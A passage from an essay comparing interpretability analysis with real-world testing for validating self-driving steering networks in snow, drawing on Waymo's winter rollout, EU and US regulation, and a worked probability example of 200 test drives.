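The second half of this argument is convincing. An explanation of a steering network might be wrong or omit something that matters, and driving the car is the obvious way to find out. The claim that running the model is sufficient follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, but those definitions assume the evaluator has suitable data. A team whose images all show dry roads can't learn how its network handles snow by running it on them.

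Shen also discusses cases where the contract's conditions aren't available before deployment. People then have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, which can include an explanation. In one of Shen's examples, an attribution analysis found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. The classifier would therefore probably detect sauce in a picture of a clean spoon and miss it in a picture without a spoon. Anyone can check both predictions with a few photographs.

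Shen also accepts that interpretability can reduce the data a team needs and help when nobody has fully specified what the model should do. Shen therefore disagrees with Lee and colleagues less than it first appears. Both would accept the spoon analysis as evidence, and both would want to see the photographs. Shen adds that people now have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model, a burden that Lee and colleagues' criteria are meant to reduce.

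### Models that are simple by design

Other researchers would use a simple model instead of explaining a complicated one. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica largely agrees with her co-blogger Keith, who argues that people can more easily see where and when to trust a simple model. He considers this especially important when the data change, because somebody has to find and correct the problem quickly.

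Keith also points out that many models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call these models a Rashomon set. If the models are simple enough to read, experts in the subject can reject the ones that are unlikely to generalise. The two steering rules belong to such a set. Anyone who has driven in snow could read the first rule and object that snow will cover the painted line.

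The evidence for this approach comes mainly from tabular data whose columns already have a meaning. One reader of the post, who estimates the fire risk of electricity poles, found that a simple logistic regression did as well as a method that combines many decision trees. Keith accepts that simple models have yet to match complex ones in some other applications.

Camera images are a harder case because a network has to measure the distance to the line from the pixels instead of reading it from a table. A simple steering rule makes it obvious that the car needs a painted line, but the measurement can still fail in ways the formula doesn't show. The planner in Motional's car had the same difficulty because its readable scenario types depended on a separate perception system.

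### How Waymo prepares for snow

Companies decide whether a self-driving car is ready for snow mainly by driving it in snow in stages and restricting where it goes in the meantime. A car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, can exclude snow for its first winters and include it later.

Waymo lists four steps: studying winter conditions, building a system that can handle them, validating it, and expanding the service. The company began with years of driving in upstate New York, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada. It validates the system on public roads, on closed courses where a car can lose traction on ice without endangering anybody, and in simulations that can continue through the summer. Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road surfaces, and that the car slows down when it detects less grip. That would help with ice that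 looks like wet asphalt, which a camera alone might miss. Waymo's account doesn't include a failure rate in snow or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how close the system is to meeting the company's standard.

In September 2025, The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, had told officials in Boston that the company had not yet validated fully driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground. Waymo began testing in Denver that month, but the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, Hannah Metzger reported in *Westword*.

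Waymo told Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, that it had gained the necessary experience elsewhere, from heavy snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, and that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. This is plausible for falling snow, which looks much the same anywhere, but less certain for the way a particular city ploughs its streets. According to Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, the company was still learning how each city responds to snow and working on where to drop off passengers when a snowbank is in the way.

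In the later stages, some cars had a Waymo worker in the driver's seat who wasn't driving, some had only passengers, and some were empty (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). By August, the newest vehicles had been carrying employees for more than a month. Public rides began in September, bringing Waymo's driverless service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The employee rides in the new vehicles and the public launch therefore took place in warm weather.

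### Where robotaxis run in snow

Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company didn't say at the launch whether its cars would drive in snow. On 23 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reported that Waymo was still testing in snow and other winter conditions. Waymo now carries the public in Denver, but it has not announced that it does so without a driver in snow.

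An operator can keep its cars out of snow by suspending the service. Waymo monitors forecasts and live weather and may stop its cars when flash floods are possible, according to the Miami Herald. It did so in San Francisco on 23 November, before the expected storms had arrived. With a similar policy for snow, the operator would have to predict the weather, which is easier than predicting how a neural network will behave in snow. But forecasts can be wrong, and snow may stay on a side street for days after the sky has cleared, so the car still has to detect when conditions exceed those it was designed for and stop somewhere safe.

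Regulators differ in how much they control that limit. In the European Union, authorities approve the weather conditions in which an automated car may drive. Regulation 2022/1426 includes environmental restrictions in its definition of the operational design domain, and requires a car that reaches the boundary to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as coming to a safe stop. Waymo, which plans to start a service in Munich in late 2027, will need approval to drive in winter weather there.

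In Colorado, Waymo certified the safety of its own technology by ticking a box on a form, and state law prevents Denver from regulating the cars. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. In its statement, the department did not specify whether better driving would be enough or whether Waymo would also have to explain why the cars had entered the zones.

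### Two hundred snowy drives and an examination in August

Suppose a company has two candidate networks with the same perfect score in sunshine. One follows the painted line and the other follows the edge of the dark surface, though the company doesn't know this. It could test each network on 200 drives next winter, examine both networks now, or do both. Assume that the examination works and identifies both rules. The company could then expect roughly the following:

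| Situation | 200 snowy drives | Examination in August |
|---|---|---|
| Snow hides the painted line | Reveals within a few drives that the first network can't cope | Predicts that the first network will lose its cue, but not where it will steer |
| Traffic has left two dark tracks | Reveals that the second network drives too far to the left | Predicts a shift of 60 cm, if the engineers think of tracks |
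| The tracks turn into a farmyard | Probably misses this if it is rare | Predicts that the second network will follow them |
| There is ice on a bend | Reveals the problem only if a drive crosses the ice | Can't reveal how the tyres will grip |

The drives require no theory of how the networks work, and they can expose problems that nobody had thought of, such as slush on a sensor. Large differences between the candidates would show up quickly, as they do with a few labelled examples. But the results depend on the route, because both networks could pass all 200 drives on a street ploughed to its edges, where the paint and the asphalt are visible again. Hunt describes Waymo's footage from Philadelphia as showing a freshly ploughed street, although the clips from New York, Denver and Detroit show harder conditions.

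Rare situations are the main weakness of the drives. If a situation occurs on a share f of snowy drives, and the drives are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)²⁰⁰.

A company that makes 200 test drives has an 87% chance of seeing at least one instance of a problem that happens on one drive in 100, but only an 18% chance for a problem that happens on one in 1,000. Even if all 200 drives went well, the true failure rate could plausibly be 1.5% per drive. If the company made all of its drives in one week and one town, it would have learned less than these figures imply.

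For the examination, engineers could swap activations on sunny frames, then test the second network on an edited photograph of tyre tracks in snow. If the network measured the distance to the right-hand track, they would predict that the car could follow a previous driver's tracks off the road. They could test this prediction by laying such tracks on a closed course. The first winter drive would then include a situation that 200 ordinary drives would probably have missed. If the car ignored the tracks and stayed on the road, the engineers would know that the explanation was wrong.

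Part of this examination is behavioural testing. Engineers can edit a photograph and record the steering angle without access to the network's internals, and an experienced winter driver might have suggested the tracks anyway. The internals are useful mainly for deciding which of the many possible edits to try. The example is also an easy case, because it assumes two simple rules that the engineers can find. A real network might use a mixture of cues that no available method can separate, or the engineers might settle on the wrong rule.

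The company could not learn from either approach how often its cars will encounter such tracks in ordinary service, which depends on the weather and other drivers. Both approaches would also miss a rare hazard that never came up on a drive and that no engineer thought to look for.

The results would apply only to the networks the company tested. If it retrained one of them in March, the new version might follow a different rule, even with the same design and data, as happened in the bracket experiments. The engineers could repeat the examination within days, but they would have to wait for snow to repeat the 200 drives.
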